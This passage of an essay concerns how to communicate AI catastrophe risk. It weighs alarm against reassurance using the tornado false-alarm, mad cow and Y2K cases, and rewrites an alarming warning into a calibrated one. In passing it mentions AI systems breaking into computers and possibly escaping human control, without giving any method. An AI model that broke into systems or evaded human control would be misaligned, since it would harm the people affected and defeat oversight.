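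The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. Kestin and Soares interpret the general rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. But listening to one skilled advocate for an hour is a poor reason to feel much surer about a question that divides experts. Organizers of such events could invite a second speaker who disagrees and survey the audience again three months later.

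### Coxon's thread as a test case

Forlini thought Coxon's thread was "more likely to create anxiety than change." After it spread, a friend who reports on arts and culture asked Forlini what to do about the coming "AI apocalypse." The thread gave the friend nothing useful to do, since an arts reporter can't impose the temporary ban it mentioned. On Witte's theory, a message that makes a threat vivid but leaves people helpless should produce that kind of anxiety.

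People who run AI companies, by contrast, could slow down their own work, and within four days several had endorsed doing so. This doesn't prove that Coxon caused the change, since the public had also recently learned of the attack on Hugging Face. But it does make Forlini's criticism stronger for the general public than for the industry. The documents and examples she demanded would help people judge whether Coxon was right, but they wouldn't help her friend decide what to do.

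### What alarm and reassurance cost

Suppose a warning reaches a million people, keeps 100,000 of them awake for a night and leads 10,000 to do something useful. That is ten sleepless nights for each person who acts. If adding a specific request tripled the number who act, the ratio would fall to about three. A campaign could replace these invented numbers with real ones by asking a sample of its audience how they slept and what they did.

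Distress can turn into fatalism. Someone who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity has little reason to support a safety law or save for retirement. Alarm can also lead officials to act before they have checked the facts or their legal authority, as the June order against Anthropic's models illustrates. The experiments with news headlines did not show another feared effect, that people stop caring about present harms.

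A missed date can damage trust in later warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that more people died in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. If everyone is still alive in 2031, many people will remember Coxon's "end of the decade" and dismiss the next warning. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over ten years has a milder form of the same problem, because even if it is correct, there is a 90% chance that the catastrophe won't have happened by 2036. A speaker who says so at the start is more likely to be believed later.

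False reassurance can be just as damaging. In 1990, during an epidemic of mad cow disease, Britain's agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of cameras to show that beef was safe. Six years later the government announced that infected cattle had probably given people a fatal brain disease, which has since killed about 180 people in Britain. A public inquiry concluded that the government's campaign of reassurance had been a mistake and had left people feeling betrayed, although the government had not lied.

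An official who promises that AI can't cause a catastrophe is taking the same gamble. It would be safer to say that current systems appear too weak to escape human control but that this could change quickly, and to name who is checking for that change.

### How successful preparation can look like a false alarm

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The problem caused failures well before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. After costly repairs, little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

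Some of the faults programmers missed were serious. A hospital computer in England miscalculated mothers' ages, and about 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down syndrome. But Italy and South Korea had spent much less than the United States and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the American money was wasted. Those countries depended less on old systems, however, and could use software that suppliers had already corrected for other customers.

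A quiet New Year in an unprepared country can be stronger evidence against a serious danger than one in a well-prepared country. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50% chance that the danger was serious, and that a quiet New Year was certain if it wasn't. If repairs gave a well-prepared country a 90% chance of a quiet night under a serious threat, a quiet night there should lower the person's belief in the danger only from 50% to 47%. If an unprepared country had just a 30% chance under the same threat, its quiet night should lower that belief from 50% to 23%, assuming it didn't benefit from anyone else's repairs.

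A government that prepares for AI attacks should record the flaws it fixes and the break-ins it blocks, and compare hospitals that installed fixes early with those that installed them late. Otherwise, a successful program will look like a waste of money at the next budget. Governments can't make that comparison for human extinction, because there is no second, unprepared world to observe.

### Rewriting a frightening statement

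Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." The sentence gives an outcome and a date, but it has no probability and nothing for the listener to do. A speaker who accepts the 1% to 10% range for a global catastrophe could tell a general audience this instead:

AI could cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Nobody can measure the chance, but a reasonable guess is 3 in 100, and it could be anywhere from 1 to 10 in 100. Some people who build AI think the danger is greater and closer. You can ask your representative for a law that requires AI companies to report within 72 hours when their systems break into someone else's computers. That law would give officials earlier warning, though it would not remove the danger.

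This differs from Coxon's claim, and a speaker who believes the risk is 30% should say 30%. It will frighten fewer people, which some campaigners will consider a fault. But listeners can check it, and it won't look foolish if nothing has happened by 2031. Its last sentence matters because people can tell when an action is too small for the threat, and a speaker who exaggerates what a reporting law can do will lose their trust.

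The action should depend on the audience. A hospital manager can install security fixes within five days, and a legislator can start drafting an emergency law. Someone already losing sleep may not need another task. It may help them more to hear that, on this estimate, there is a 97% chance of no such disaster by 2050.
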